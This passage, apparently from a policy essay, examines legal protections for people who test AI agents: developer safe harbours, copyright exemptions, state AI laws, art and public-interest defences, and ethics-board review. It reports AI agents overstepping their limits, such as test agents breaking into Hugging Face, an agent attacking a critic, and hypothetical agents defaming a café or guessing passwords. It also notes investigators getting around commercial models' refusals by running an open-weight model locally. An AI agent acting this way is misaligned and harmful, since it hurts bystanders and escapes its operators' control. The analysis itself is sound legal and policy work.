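Pressure on the companies has had mixed results. In March 2024, more than 350 researchers and advocates signed an open letter calling for a safe harbour, according to Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* (2025), a policy brief by several of the same researchers. The brief repeated the finding that no major developer offered comprehensive protection, although many had pledged at the White House in July 2023 to encourage outsiders to find and report problems.

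*What Ten State AI Bills Mean for Security Research* notes that by August 2026 several laboratories were voluntarily running programmes for vetted outside researchers. Its publisher, Disclose.io, wants the laboratories to put their vetting criteria in writing, so that people without an institutional affiliation can qualify. Draft guidance from the US standards agency NIST recommends a safe harbour for outside safety researchers who act in good faith, but developers are free to ignore it.

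Some companies became more cautious in early September. OpenAI rated its forthcoming GPT-6 Astra model "Critical" for hacking ability, and Google restricted a cybersecurity model to vetted defenders. Anthropic paused external safety testing at about the same time, according to the newsletter *Policy Pulse* (2026). A developer has good reason to restrict a model that can break into other people's systems, since anyone can claim to be a tester. But outsiders then depend on the developer to invite them. METR and Redwood Research, for example, examined the attack on Hugging Face because OpenAI asked them to.

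A promise not to sue also does little good if the model refuses to do the work. When Hugging Face's staff investigated that attack, the safeguards on commercial models blocked their first attempts at forensic analysis. They switched to an open-weight model, which anybody can download, and ran it on their own machines. Testers who do this need no account, so they can't be suspended. Longpre and colleagues give this as one reason Meta's Llama models are popular with testers. Running the model locally also means that no developer is watching what the agent does.

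### HackerOne's standard promise

In January, HackerOne (2026) announced its AI Research Safe Harbor, which extends its standard wording for security research to tests of AI systems. Companies that want to invite outside testing can adopt this wording, which commits them to granting researchers limited exemptions from their terms of service and to supporting researchers if a third party brings a claim over authorised research.

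The promise covers attempts to probe a model's behaviour, bypass its safeguards, produce unintended outputs or test its robustness. It does not add to the list of systems outsiders may test, which HackerOne calls the programme's scope. If a bank lets outsiders test its website but not its customer-service chatbot, adopting the AI safe harbour does not open the chatbot to testing.

HackerOne's safe harbour protection is more durable than those that Anthropic and Meta offered in 2024. Under its guidance, written mainly for security research, a company should not decide by itself that a tester acted in bad faith, and it cannot withdraw protection retroactively because of a later disagreement. This matters to someone testing an agent because the developer may be much less friendly after reading the results. If there is clear evidence of bad faith, the safe harbour is treated as never having applied.

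HackerOne turns on its older safe harbour, for conventional security research, by default in new programmes, but each organisation has to opt in to the AI version. The AI version's listed commitments do not include keeping a tester's account open, although an exemption from the terms of service would remove one reason to close it.

The promise applies only to AI systems that the adopting organisation owns or controls. Suppose the colleague's agent bargains with an online shop's chatbot and persuades it to refund a purchase she never made. If the shop has adopted the safe harbour and put its chatbot in scope, she may be able to treat the conversation as authorised testing, provided she reports it and returns the money. If the agent deceives a human shop assistant instead, the safe harbour does not protect her, because the assistant is not an AI system.

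### The copyright exemption that testers did not get

Researchers have also sought protection from liability under copyright law. Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act prohibits bypassing technical measures that control access to copyrighted works, including software. Every three years, the Librarian of Congress can grant temporary exemptions on the Copyright Office's recommendation. One exemption already covers good-faith security research.

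IPWatchdog's *Copyright Office Denies Proposed AI Security Research Exemption in Triennial Rulemaking* (2024) reported that in October 2024 the Copyright Office turned down a request for another exemption, covering "trustworthiness" research on AI systems. According to Law360's *AI Researchers Lose Bid For DMCA Anti-Hacking Carveout*, Shira Perlmutter, the head of the Office, concluded that the researchers' difficulties arose from companies' control of their own platforms and not from section 1201. This seems right about account suspensions, since a copyright exemption would not oblige Midjourney to reopen an account. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration, another federal agency, would have supported an exemption modelled on the one for security research.

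In its refusal, the Copyright Office took the view that section 1201 does not forbid jailbreak prompts, opening a new account after a ban, or getting around a limit on how quickly a user can send requests, according to the Center for Cybersecurity Policy. A developer who threatened to sue under section 1201 over any of these would therefore have a weak case. But a researcher who breaks encryption to study something other than security probably still risks liability under that section.

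In the round now under way, the U.S. Copyright Office proposed on 28 October 2026 to renew every existing exemption except one for repairing medical devices, so security researchers should keep theirs until October 2030. The Office's *Tenth Triennial Section 1201 Proceeding, 2027 Cycle* sorts the requests for new or wider exemptions into ten classes and sets deadlines of 7 December for supporters' evidence, 22 February 2027 for opponents' evidence and 22 March for replies.

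A copyright exemption for AI research would do little to protect public experiments with agents. The security exemption expressly provides no defence under other laws, including the CFAA, and an AI version would probably have the same limit. It would not help against a complaint from the owner of the concert venue's calendar, because that complaint would not be about copyright.

### How new AI laws treat testing

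American legislators have mostly dealt with testing in laws about other subjects. California, Illinois, New York and Connecticut have passed laws that require large developers to plan for catastrophes, meaning more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. Developers must consider, among other dangers, a cyberattack by a model acting without meaningful human oversight. Disclose.io's review notes that an authorised test can also fit this description, because nobody supervises each step the agent takes.

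Connecticut deals with the problem in its definition of a cyberattack, which covers an intrusion only if the intruder lacked permission or exceeded it, and only if the intrusion damaged data or a system or made it unusable. The university test of ARTEMIS falls outside the definition because the owner had agreed to it. OpenAI's agents had no permission from Hugging Face, so calling the exercise a test would not exclude it from the definition if it also caused the required damage.

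That last condition leaves a gap for privacy. If the dental researcher's agent reads three thousand patients' records and changes nothing, it has neither damaged the data nor made them unavailable, but the patients may still be furious. The definition also doesn't protect any tester from a lawsuit. It only specifies which dangers large developers should plan for, which gives them less reason to block authorised work. Disclose.io would like other states to copy the definition and add a sentence stating that the law does not require developers to restrict good-faith research on systems the user is allowed to test.

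New York exempts accredited colleges and universities doing academic AI research from the duties it places on developers, but has no equivalent exemption for independent researchers. This apparent unfairness doesn't affect the artist directly, because the law applies to developers with at least $500 million in annual revenue and she has $100 a week. The exemption is more worrying as a precedent. If a later law offers testers real immunity and uses the same eligibility test, it would exclude a careful artist even though a careless university team would qualify.

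Under Michigan's bill, evaluating a model does not count as deploying it. This exclusion would cover a developer's tests of its own model but not a researcher's use of that model against somebody else's system. The FRONTIER Act, a federal bill, would stop states from imposing new substantive duties on AI developers in the areas it covers, and it has no provision for security research either.

The proposed AI Kill Switch Act reportedly excludes incidents during red-teaming. Such an exclusion makes sense because testers try to provoke bad behaviour, and developers would have a reason to test less if every success inside a sealed environment counted as an incident.

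Whether such an exclusion would cover the tests that caused harm in 2026 depends on what "red-teaming" and "during" mean. In computer security, a red team is a group with permission to imitate an attack on an organisation. Hugging Face gave no permission, so under that definition the exclusion would not cover the attack on it. Longpre and colleagues use the term for outsiders' tests of released systems, which would leave out a developer's internal tests. But many people in AI call any deliberate attempt to provoke dangerous behaviour red-teaming, and OpenAI's lawyers could argue that a test of hacking ability qualifies. If they were right, and if "during" referred only to time, the exclusion would cover the most serious agent incident of the year.

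That would be a bad result. Tests are excluded because their effects are expected to stay inside the test, and in these cases they didn't. An exclusion limited to events on systems whose owners had agreed would protect honest testing, and the rules would still apply to the break-ins at Hugging Face and the companies that Anthropic's models entered. Even the broad version might harm the victims less than they feared, because an exemption from a duty to report an incident or shut down a model would not by itself stop Hugging Face from suing for negligence.

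### What the promises leave out

Suppose the colleague does everything that Longpre et al. ask. She registers her test, her university vouches for her, and the developer makes both promises. In the second week, her agent falsely tells forty shopkeepers that health inspectors have closed a café, and the café loses a weekend's trade. The developer will not sue her, but its promises do not bind the café's owner, who can sue her for defamation.

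The developer's support would not help her much. The developer could confirm that she was doing genuine research, but that would only be evidence of good faith, and the owner's lawyer will ask whether she took reasonable care. A judge may give little weight to permission from a company on the other side of the country. She may also lose the developer's protection, because she promised to stay in scope and avoid harm. A security researcher in Portugal may similarly lose the law's protection if a scan crashes a server.

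Longpre and colleagues describe their aim as "indemnifying" public-interest research, but their proposed commitments do not include paying anyone. A real indemnity would be more useful here. If the developer agreed to cover claims arising from a registered test, up to a fixed sum, the café would get its money and the researcher would keep her savings. Developers are unlikely to offer this to everyone with an account, but they might offer it to a few testers whose plans they had read, or require those testers to buy insurance.

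Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) seem aware of this danger in *Frontier AI Auditing*. They want independent experts to inspect AI companies' safety practices with access to confidential information, and recommend safe harbours for good-faith research and auditing that avoid "a liability gap". Protection would depend on following established best practices. Auditors can draw on such practices from other industries, but nobody has yet established any for experiments in which an autonomous agent deals with café owners.

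The promise not to suspend accounts can also leave bystanders exposed to a harmful agent. Closing an account is unfair to a chatbot tester who has hurt nobody, but it may be the quickest way to stop an agent that is harming someone. MJ Rathbun kept running for six days after it attacked Shambaugh. If its operator had held a strong technical safe harbour, a developer that noticed the attack might have hesitated to intervene. A promise for agents should therefore let the developer halt the agent at once when an outsider complains, and protect the researcher's access to her records and her other work while somebody reviews the case.

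### Would clear rules bring testing into view?

Supporters of safe harbours can reply that bystanders are already exposed to agents run in secret. A researcher who fears suspension can open a second account under another name or download a model and run it at home. Rathbun's operator spread the work across several companies so that none of them could see all of it. With a safe harbour, the developer would have a plan, a timetable and a person to contact. It could refuse to register an agent with unlimited email, or require an address where strangers can reach a human.

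This argument is strong for researchers with reputations and jobs to protect, and Longpre and colleagues give some reason to believe it. They report that many testers wait to see what others get away with before they begin, and that cautious testers share their findings only with close contacts. Clear permission should change both habits. But these accounts describe people testing models for flaws, mostly through text. Nobody has compared how much harm agents do to strangers with and without a safe harbour, and Longpre and colleagues call for more evidence on the trade-offs.

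The argument is weaker for people who don't want to be identified. Rathbun's operator had no obvious wish to explain the project to a developer, and a promise not to sue would not have changed that. The artist might be glad to register, but in the scheme that Longpre and colleagues propose, the company checks whether an account belongs to a recognised academic or research institution. Under that test, the artist who exposed Midjourney's plagiarism problem would have needed a university to vouch for the work. A gallery could perhaps vouch for an art project, if it were willing to answer for what the agent did.

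Registration also helps bystanders only if somebody monitors the registered agents. When OpenAI ran a hacking test on its own models, it had more information about the test than any outside tester would put on a registration form. It still took twelve days from the start of the main attack to find out what the models had done to Hugging Face.

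## Art and public-interest defences

The gallery artist can argue that her project is art, or that the public benefits from seeing what an agent does, and that a prosecutor or judge should take this into account. She can argue this even though she has no security flaw to report, no promise from a developer and no university to vouch for her. In 2015 a Swiss prosecutor accepted such an argument about the Random Darknet Shopper.

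### The Random Darknet Shopper

In 2014 the artists Carmen Weisskopf and Domagoj Smoljo, who work as !Mediengruppe Bitnik, made the Shopper, a simple program that bought things on Agora. Agora was a darknet market, which people could reach only with software that hides their identity. *My robot bought illegal drugs* (Eveleth, 2015) describes how the program received $100 in bitcoin every Wednesday, picked an item at random and had it sent to Switzerland. The Kunst Halle, a gallery in St. Gallen, displayed the purchases.

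The program bought twelve items in three months. Sophos' *Police seize robot and its shopping* (2015) lists among them counterfeit jeans, a baseball cap with a hidden camera, a platinum Visa card, a set of fire-brigade master keys and a scan of a Hungarian passport. According to EPFL's *Random Darknet Shopper*, the sixth order was a pack of ten yellow ecstasy pills from Germany. Next Nature reports that the seller had sealed them in foil inside a DVD case. The artists opened the parcel and exhibited the pills with the other purchases.

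They had wanted something like this to be possible. In Exposing the Invisible's *Anonymity*, Smoljo describes trying to make "a piece of art which is out of our control". They had also consulted a lawyer, who pointed out that artistic freedom in Switzerland allows artists to breach certain laws. According to Vice (2015), they expected the bot's small allowance to limit what it could buy. The allowance was too small for large quantities of anything, but it covered the pills, which cost $48.

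The police heard about the pills on a Friday evening. On Monday 12 January 2015, the day after the exhibition closed, the St. Gallen prosecutor's office seized the entire work, including the computer. Andreas Baumann, a spokesman for the office, told Vice's German office that the police had come because of the ecstasy and wanted to make sure nobody could get hold of it. He said that in any similar exhibition the artists "could just replace the ecstasy with other yellow pills."

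Three months later the prosecutor dropped the case. Gorton (2015), in *Police release MDMA-buying online art bot without charge*, quotes the artists' announcement that they had got everything back except the pills, which the authorities had tested, found to be real and destroyed. The artists also published some of the prosecutor's reasons, which Aksioma's *Random Darknet Shopper (Live Version)* (2016) reproduces. The prosecutor considered possessing the ecstasy "a reasonable means" of starting a public debate, and held that the overriding interest in the questions the work raised justified exhibiting the drugs despite a small risk to other people.

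The Washington Times (2015) quotes a more practical explanation from Thomas Hansjakob, who spoke for the St. Gallen authorities. He said that the pills were safe where they were, that nobody could take them away, and that the artists had never intended to sell or swallow them.

Smoljo and Weisskopf did not blame the bot. Smoljo told the *Guardian* that they owned the drugs and that "we are responsible for everything the bot does, as we executed the code". He relied instead on the Swiss constitution's protection of art. Weisskopf later told Vice that they had never possessed the drugs, arguing that possession usually means the police find drugs in somebody's pockets. That argument is hard to reconcile with Smoljo's statement, and it probably would not have convinced a judge, since the artists had put the pills in a display case.

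The reasons the artists published concern only the ecstasy. Sophos calls the passport scan bogus, but if it showed a real person's passport, a gallery had displayed a bystander's identity document. The artists also paid a drug dealer, though $48 can't have made much difference to the trade.

### Why other artists cannot rely on the decision

A final order closing a Swiss criminal case counts as an acquittal, as Jesus.ch's *Strafverfahren gegen christliche Schule und Gemeinde eingestellt* notes in a report on an unrelated case in the same canton. Weisskopf and Smoljo therefore had little reason to fear a second prosecution over the same pills. But the order set no precedent, because no judge ever considered whether artistic freedom excuses the possession of drugs. A prosecutor in Zurich could charge the next artist, and the court there could convict without having to explain the different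 outcome in St. Gallen.

While the case was open, Smoljo guessed that prosecutors could not allow artists to buy drugs for use as art. Closing the case let them spare these two artists without deciding anything binding about other artists. It also let the state keep the drugs, because Swiss prosecutors can confiscate objects in the same order that closes a case, as the Anklagekammer, a St. Gallen court, explains in *AK.2024.404*.

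The result might have been different abroad. Britain's National Crime Agency said of the bot that buying ecstasy was obviously illegal in the UK and that any criminal liability would have to be assessed case by case, according to Techdirt's *Autonomous Bot Seized For Illegal Purchases*. Naked Security's *Robot that was "busted" for buying drugs on the Dark Web* reports that the artists still ran the bot again, on a different darknet market, for a London exhibition in December 2015. In an interview reposted on Scalar, Weisskopf says its first purchases there were some firecrackers, a fake Lacoste shirt and two devices for mining bitcoin.

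The artists could hardly have claimed to be surprised if the London bot had bought drugs. It is debatable whether they could have claimed this even the first time, because the law professor Ryan Calo had discussed a hypothetical shopping bot of this kind before the Shopper existed. Calo's *A Robot Really Committed A Crime* suggests that the programmer of such a bot might lack criminal intent, because she meant to surprise herself and not to buy contraband, which would leave a crime without a perpetrator. Splinter's *Robots are starting to break the law* quotes a stricter view, that deliberately leaving a bot on the darknet until it comes back with something illegal is hard to distinguish from intending it.

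The odds favour the less forgiving view. Suppose that only one in ten of the listings the bot could afford was for drugs. Twelve random purchases would still have had about a 72% chance (1 − 0.9¹²) of including drugs at least once. The artists could have worked this out beforehand, which is very strong evidence of foresight, though foresight isn't quite the same as intention.

Nobody can do the same calculation for an agent that plans its own steps, because it does not pick its acts at random from a list. Burkhard Schafer, a professor of computational legal theory, told Eveleth that the law on dogs could deal with this. Dog owners cannot control everything their dogs do, but they are responsible for harm they could foresee, even if they could not predict the particular injury. The gallery artist could have predicted that her agent might cause a nuisance, even though she could not have predicted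 that it would get into a venue's calendar.

She is also worse placed than Bitnik because her agent's acts affected other people's walls, inboxes and computers, whereas the pills stayed in a case in a gallery, where they put almost nobody at risk. According to Obiter Dicta's *This Bot Needs a Lawyer*, though, an earlier Bitnik project accidentally overrode a national television station in Jamaica and broadcast the artists' material across large parts of the island.

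### Art on other people's property

Three decades before the Shopper, Swiss courts treated another artist much more harshly. Harald Naegeli, known as the Sprayer of Zurich, had painted figures on more than 100 public and private buildings. The Zurich court sentenced him to nine months in prison and ordered him to pay 101,534.60 francs in damages (Dalla-Barba, 2021, *Comentários sobre o caso "Grafiteiro de Zurique"*). Naegeli had moved to Germany by the time his last Swiss appeal failed, and Switzerland asked for his extradition.

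Naegeli asked Germany's Federal Constitutional Court to prevent it, because the German constitution protects artistic freedom unusually strongly. Dimter's *Wo beginnt, wo endet die Kunstfreiheit?* explains that ordinary laws can limit freedom of opinion, but the state can restrict art only for reasons found in the constitution itself. The court rejected his complaint in March 1984. The judges accepted that his figures were art but held that artistic freedom does not, from the outset, extend to using or damaging other people's property without permission. They reasoned that artists in both countries could develop their art fully without doing so.

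Dalla-Barba admires this approach because it spares judges from deciding whether the figures were good or whether they mattered more than the walls. German courts have since moved towards weighing the two interests openly. In *Vorlesung Staatsrecht II*, a lecture course on constitutional rights, Durner treats the 1984 ruling as restrictive and considers it more transparent to weigh the interests.

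Germany's protection of artistic freedom has not done much for artists who damage property. In 2021 the Constitutional Court held that artistic freedom cannot normally justify using someone else's property, let alone damaging it without compensation. In that case, Wolfram Kastner had damaged a family grave to protest against its memorial to Alfred Jodl, a general executed after the Second World War. Many Germans would sympathise with his message, but the Munich courts ordered him to pay a descendant about €4,000, according to the Bundesvereinigung Opfer der NS-Militärjustiz (2021), an association that supports him.

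Weighing artistic freedom against other people's rights can help an artist whose intrusion is slight. In a 2016 case about sampling, where musicians reuse short extracts of other people's recordings, the court held that the owners' commercial interests may have to give way if the use harms those interests only a little. Durner also cites a ruling that the state should interfere less the closer an act is to the core of artistic creation, particularly the making of the work. When an artist uses an agent, making the work is hard to separate from showing it, so the gallery artist could argue that the six hundred emails are the work. A German court might be open to this argument for a polite email, but is unlikely to accept it for posters on somebody else's wall.

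In a case about the novel *Esra*, the court accepted that artists may base characters on real people, but said that artists may have to disguise those people to avoid violating their rights. The artist could similarly remove the names from her agent's correspondence on the gallery screen without the exhibition losing much.

### General laws in the United States

American courts give artists less room when a law was not aimed at expression. In *United States v. O'Brien* (1968), a man who had burned his draft card outside a Boston courthouse argued that the First Amendment, which protects free speech, covered the act as a protest. The Supreme Court upheld his conviction. It held that a law restricting expression only incidentally is valid if it meets four conditions:

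1. The government has the constitutional power to pass it.
2. It serves an important or substantial interest.
3. That interest has nothing to do with suppressing expression.
4. The restriction is no greater than the interest requires.

Laws against hacking, vandalism and drug possession meet these conditions easily. Legislators wrote them to protect computers, buildings and people's health, and they apply whether or not the offender is expressing anything. The artist would have a better case if officials objected to her message, for example if a city charged her over a poster that mocked the mayor but ignored concert posters on the same wall.

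The First Amendment also played little part in the best-known American prosecution of an artist who worked with risky-looking material. Steve Kurtz, an art professor in Buffalo, made work about biotechnology. In May 2004 his wife died in her sleep, and he called the emergency services. They noticed his laboratory equipment, and the FBI began to investigate him for bioterrorism. The bacteria in the house were generally harmless. Prosecutors then charged him with mail and wire fraud, because the geneticist Robert Ferrell had obtained the bacteria, worth $256, for him through the University of Pittsburgh's account with a supplier.

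After almost four years, a federal judge dismissed the charges against Kurtz in April 2008 because the facts alleged did not amount to the crime, a reason that had nothing to do with art. Ferrell had already pleaded guilty to a misdemeanour. A safe harbour would have been most useful to Kurtz in the first month. The case should also worry operators whose agents break the terms of a website or a model's developer, because prosecutors built a serious charge on what many people saw as a breach of a supplier's contract.

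### Breaking a law to expose a danger

Journalists have a longer history than artists of committing an offence to prove that other people could commit it. The European Court of Human Rights ruled on two such cases in 2016, and the journalists lost both.

*Salihu and Others v. Sweden* began when the newspaper *Expressen* set out to show, after a series of shootings in Malmö, how easily people could buy illegal guns. Its reporter Diamant Salihu bought one, and the newspaper soon handed it to the police. Swedish courts convicted and fined Salihu and two editors for firearms offences. The European Court of Human Rights found no violation of their freedom of expression. It reasoned that Sweden had not stopped them from publishing, that they had knowingly broken an ordinary criminal law, that they could have illustrated the availability of guns in other ways, and that the penalty was moderate.

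The reporter in *Erdtmann v. Germany* tested airport security after the attacks of 11 September 2001. He carried a knife in his hand luggage through the checks and onto several flights, filmed this with a hidden camera and used the footage in a television report. A German court convicted him of taking a weapon on board, but gave him only a suspended fine. The Strasbourg judges again rejected the complaint, because he had been convicted for carrying the knife and not for the report, and he could have got rid of the knife once he was past the security check.

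Both rulings depend on the last step the journalists took, which was boarding the plane in Erdtmann's case and buying the gun in *Expressen*'s. Erdtmann had already exposed the weakness in security before he boarded, and *Expressen* had learned a good deal once a seller was willing to deal with its reporter. This reasoning is a little unfair to *Expressen*, because a seller may be bluffing, and only a purchase proves that the gun exists. But an illegal gun is dangerous enough for a court to want a very good reason for buying one.

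By this standard, the St. Gallen prosecutor was generous. Bitnik could have displayed the listing and an empty DVD case, or the other yellow pills that Baumann suggested, and visitors would have understood the point. The artists also wanted to learn whether strangers on an anonymous market keep their promises. They had to buy things to find out, but buying the jeans would have been enough. European human rights law sets only a minimum, so a national prosecutor may be more lenient than the Strasbourg court requires.

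### Lies that the law tolerates

Researchers who look for discrimination have done better, although their method depends on lying. In a typical housing test, two people who differ only in race ask the same landlord about the same kind of flat, which neither wants to rent. In *Havens Realty Corp. v. Coleman* (1982), the US Supreme Court allowed a Black tester to sue a company that had falsely told her it had no vacancies. Congress had given everyone a right to truthful information about housing, and she did not lose that right by pretending to be interested. A white tester could not sue on the same basis, because the company had told that tester the truth.

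*Sandvig v. Barr* (2020) concerned an online version of this method. Academic researchers wanted to create false profiles and job adverts to test whether hiring websites' algorithms discriminated. They planned to mark the adverts as fictitious so that real applicants would not waste time on them. The websites' terms prohibited false information, and the researchers feared prosecution under the CFAA, so they sued the government before starting. A federal judge in Washington ruled that breaking a consumer website's terms of service is not by itself a crime under the Act. Because the planned research would therefore not violate the provision at issue, he dismissed the case without deciding whether the constitution protected it.

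These tests impose very little on the people they deceive. A landlord loses a few minutes and only has to treat a customer lawfully. There is also no obvious honest alternative, because a landlord who discriminates is unlikely to admit it in a survey. The testers follow a script, partly for fairness and partly because the comparison is worthless if one of them improvises.

An agent could send housing enquiries far more cheaply than people can, and if it kept to the script, its operator could rely on much the same arguments. But if a landlord asked for proof of income, an agent trying to get a viewing might forge a payslip, where a human tester would make an excuse. *Sandvig* would not help the operator then, because forging a document can be a crime regardless of the website's terms.

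The UK's Data Protection Act 2018 makes it an offence to identify people, without permission, from data that an organisation has stripped of names, but it provides two public-interest defences. The first covers people who are testing how well the organisation has hidden identities, if they intend no damage or distress and reasonably believe that the public interest justifies the test. They must tell the regulator or the organisation without undue delay, and within 72 hours where feasible. The second covers people who act with a view to publishing journalistic, academic, artistic or literary material and reasonably believe that the public interest justifies what they do.

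This defence is one of the few that mention artists by name, but it fits agents badly. Suppose an artist's agent finds a hospital's anonymised records and matches some of them to local people in order to send them personal invitations. A person can commit the offence recklessly, so the artist might be liable without having known about the matching. She could then be unable to use the artistic defence, because she would have to show that she believed this particular act was justified, and she did not know it was happening.

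### When nobody chose the act

The journalists and testers chose what they did, so courts could ask whether the public interest justified it. When an agent does something its operator didn't choose, she can only give reasons for running it with the tools and freedom she gave it.

This may help her show that the experiment had public importance. An agent that guesses a password because somebody told it to become well known teaches readers something about agents, whereas a reporter who buys a gun shows them what a determined reporter can do. The lesson about agents is more convincing because nobody asked for the break-in. A court that cared about public debate could give this real weight, as the St. Gallen prosecutor did with a much simpler bot.

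The lawful alternatives weaken her case again. She could have shown that the agent guesses passwords by building a fake booking calendar with a weak password, or by asking a dozen venues to let the agent try theirs. Her case for the emails is stronger, because it is hard to learn how strangers react to an agent without letting it write to some of them. That might justify sending twenty emails, but it would not justify six hundred.

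Judges would also have to identify a different unnecessary step. In Erdtmann's case it was boarding the plane. For the artist it may be removing approvals, or giving the agent a browser that could open login pages, and she can be asked to justify those choices. If she had blocked every login page and the agent had still found a way in, a court might conclude that she had gone no further than she needed to.

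What the artist does once she finds out also matters. *Expressen* gave the gun to the police, while Bitnik put the pills on display. For most agents, the equivalent of handing in the gun would be to switch the agent off, tell the person affected and undo the damage. The venue told the artist about the calendar, so she cannot claim credit for reporting it, but she could still delete the false event and switch the agent off that afternoon.

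An operator can also do less to reassure a court about risk. Erdtmann knew that he was not going to use the knife, and Hansjakob could rely on the artists not wanting to sell their pills. Good intentions make an illegal act safer when the person who has them controls what happens next. The artist running an agent doesn't want to hurt anyone either, but the agent decides what to write to the next stranger. A court would need a stronger safeguard from her, such as software that limits how many people the agent can reach.

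Even an artist who fails on several of these points may receive a mild penalty. Erdtmann was convicted, but his fine was suspended, so he might never have to pay it. Courts can treat an artist the same way under existing law, and a light penalty has some advantages over an exemption. It lets the court recognise the value of the work, gives the artist a reason to be careful and leaves bystanders free to sue. But the artist learns that the penalty will be light only after a trial, and a criminal record can prevent her from getting a visa or a teaching job. For a large AI company, a suspended fine would be almost no penalty.

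### Whether artists need a rule of their own

The best argument for a separate rule is that the existing ones leave artists out. Security safe harbours require a search for flaws, and developers' promises usually protect people who test models. An artist may want to know something else, such as how a café owner feels about hearing from a machine. Bitnik asked the public who is responsible for a bot's crimes more than eleven years before the Senate hearing on attacks by AI agents. They also learned something about darknet markets, since all twelve items arrived and a seller who could not deliver a handbag returned the money.

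Germany's constitution offers some support, since it protects art and science in the same sentence. The Constitutional Court defines science as any serious, planned attempt to find the truth, which excludes a good deal of art. A law that protected agent experiments only when they qualified as science would therefore exclude a careful artwork while covering a bad study.

However, anyone can call an experiment art. Germany's Constitutional Court has accepted that art cannot be defined in general terms, though judges still have to decide in each case whether something qualifies. Durner describes how they combine several tests: whether the work is a free creative expression of the artist's impressions and experiences, whether it belongs to a recognised type, and whether people can keep finding new meanings in it. A spam campaign presented with a thoughtful text on a gallery wall might well pass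 the third test.

German courts can define art broadly because calling something art doesn't settle whether the law protects it. Naegeli went to prison even though his figures were art. If an exemption protected all artists from liability, the definition would decide the case, and spammers would argue that their spam was art. People can also apply such a label after the fact, as MJ Rathbun's operator did in explaining the attack on Shambaugh as part of a "social experiment".

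The threat of a small fine may also attract some artists as much as it deters them, so it does less to protect bystanders. While the St. Gallen investigation was open, Weisskopf told a Swiss newspaper that it "only proves the relevance of what we are doing". Smoljo recalls hearing a suggestion that they could have called the police themselves, because a raid was good for the story, and he rather wished they had thought of it.

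Bystanders have no reason to care whether an experiment is art. The owner of a wall pays the same to clean it whether the posters came from an artist or an advertising agency. Smoljo says that Bitnik want to expose only systems, never people, which is a much more useful distinction than the one between art and everything else. A court can check whether an exhibition hid the names of the people an agent wrote to, or whether the agent could reach them at all.

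Artists need to be included in a general public-interest defence more than they need a separate one. The British data protection defence for published material shows how to draft this. It lists art beside journalism and academic work and applies the same test to all three. For agents, the test would have to cover what the operator believed and did when she set up the experiment, since she may know nothing about what the agent goes on to do. A plan dated before the start would help to expose people who claim an artistic purpose only after complaints arrive. The gallery could hold the plan if someone there was willing to read it and take calls about the experiment.

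## Review by research ethics boards

Most universities have a committee that reviews plans for research on people before the work begins. Americans call it an institutional review board (IRB), and most other countries call it a research ethics committee. Its approval is not a safe harbour, but lawmakers could make approval a condition of one. This would be difficult because these committees developed to review studies by researchers who know what they are going to do to people, and researchers testing an autonomous agent may not know what it will do.

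### How an American board decides

Suppose a university researcher with a federal grant wants to see how far her agent will go when nobody stops it, and plans to let it deal with local shopkeepers. The grant brings her under the Common Rule, which many US federal agencies apply to research on people that they conduct, support or regulate.

The board first decides whether a project is research. The US Department of Health and Human Services' *Unofficial Revised Common Rule Regulatory Text* (2018) defines research as a systematic investigation "designed to develop or contribute to generalizable knowledge". The colleague's project qualifies. The gallery artist's probably doesn't, because she wants to produce an exhibition rather than a general finding.

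Next, the board asks whether the research has human subjects. A subject is a living individual about whom the researcher obtains information through intervention, interaction or the use of their identifiable private information. Interaction includes communication between researcher and subject. If a shopkeeper answers the agent's email and the colleague analyses the answer, the shopkeeper should count as a subject, although the colleague might object that the agent did the communicating.

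Anonymous surveys are usually exempt from review. So are brief, harmless experiments, such as asking adults to play an online game, if the participants agree beforehand. If the researcher plans to mislead them about the study, they must also agree to that. The colleague has not asked anyone to agree, so she needs approval.

A board has at least five members, including a scientist, a non-scientist and someone with no other tie to the university. It can approve a project, demand changes or refuse it, and the university's officials cannot overrule a refusal. Before approving a project, the board must find that the researcher has minimised the risks to subjects, and that the remaining risks are reasonable given any benefits to subjects and the importance of the expected knowledge. For example, a member might ask why the researcher needs two hundred shopkeepers if twenty would be enough.

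Normally each subject must also give informed consent, after hearing what the study is for, what risks the researcher can foresee and that they may stop at any time. Under the general waiver, a board may dispense with consent only if it finds that:

1. the research involves no more than minimal risk to the subjects;
2. the researcher could not practicably do it without the waiver;
3. she could not practicably do it without any identifiable information she plans to use;
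4. the waiver will not harm the subjects' rights and welfare;
5. she will give subjects further information afterwards, whenever appropriate.

An agent's risk is hard to judge. Risk is minimal if "the probability and magnitude of harm or discomfort anticipated" are no greater than in daily life or a routine examination. One odd email is part of daily life for most shopkeepers, but the colleague cannot anticipate everything her agent will write. A board that counted only the harms she could name would reward her for not looking for others. It would do better to consider what the agent could do with the tools she gives it. An agent that picks from ten approved messages poses little risk, but one that can write anything to anyone probably poses more than the waiver allows.

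A researcher may also be tempted to call consent impracticable when she really means that people would say no.

After approval, a researcher must get the board's agreement before changing the study, except to remove an immediate hazard to subjects. Read literally, this rule could require her to return to the board whenever her agent was going to do something new. It would be more workable for the board to approve limits, such as which channels the agent may use and how many people it may contact, so that only changes to those limits need another decision. Boards review riskier studies at least once a year, but annual review is far too infrequent for an agent that can write to hundreds of people overnight.

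### People and harms outside the rule

If a researcher studies how shopkeepers reply when her agent falsely tells them that health inspectors have closed a café, the shopkeepers are research subjects. The café's owner is not a subject, even though he loses business, because the researcher never contacts him or collects information about him.

The test for approval refers only to risks to subjects. HHS's text does require prompt reports of unanticipated problems "involving risks to subjects or others", so the board should learn of damage to the café after it happens. Even then, the board's express power to halt a study over unexpected serious harm applies only to harm to subjects. A sensible board would ask about the café's owner anyway, but the rule does not require it to.

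Boards are also instructed to ignore some consequences of a study's results. Under the Code of Federal Regulations (2020), they should not count "possible long-range effects of applying knowledge gained in the research" among the risks they are responsible for. eCFR's *Criteria for IRB approval of research* shows the same restriction in the Justice Department's version of the rule as of July 2026. Both give effects on public policy as the example, and there is good reason to stop a committee from blocking a study because its findings might help the wrong party.

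The restriction can make a board's judgement of experiments with agents one-sided. If the colleague discovers which instructions make an agent most likely to harass its critics, the board may count the importance of that knowledge in her favour but should not count the chance that harassers will use it. The restriction does not apply to harm done by the experiment itself, so it gives the board no reason to overlook the café.

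Approval does not protect the researcher from legal claims either. At most, it helps her show that she took care. A consent form cannot ask subjects to give up their right to sue for negligence, and the café's owner, who signed nothing, keeps all of his claims. A prosecutor can still bring charges over a break-in that the board failed to foresee.

Most people who run agents in public never deal with an ethics board. The Common Rule applies to federally funded or regulated research, so artists, hobbyists and companies testing their own products usually need no review.

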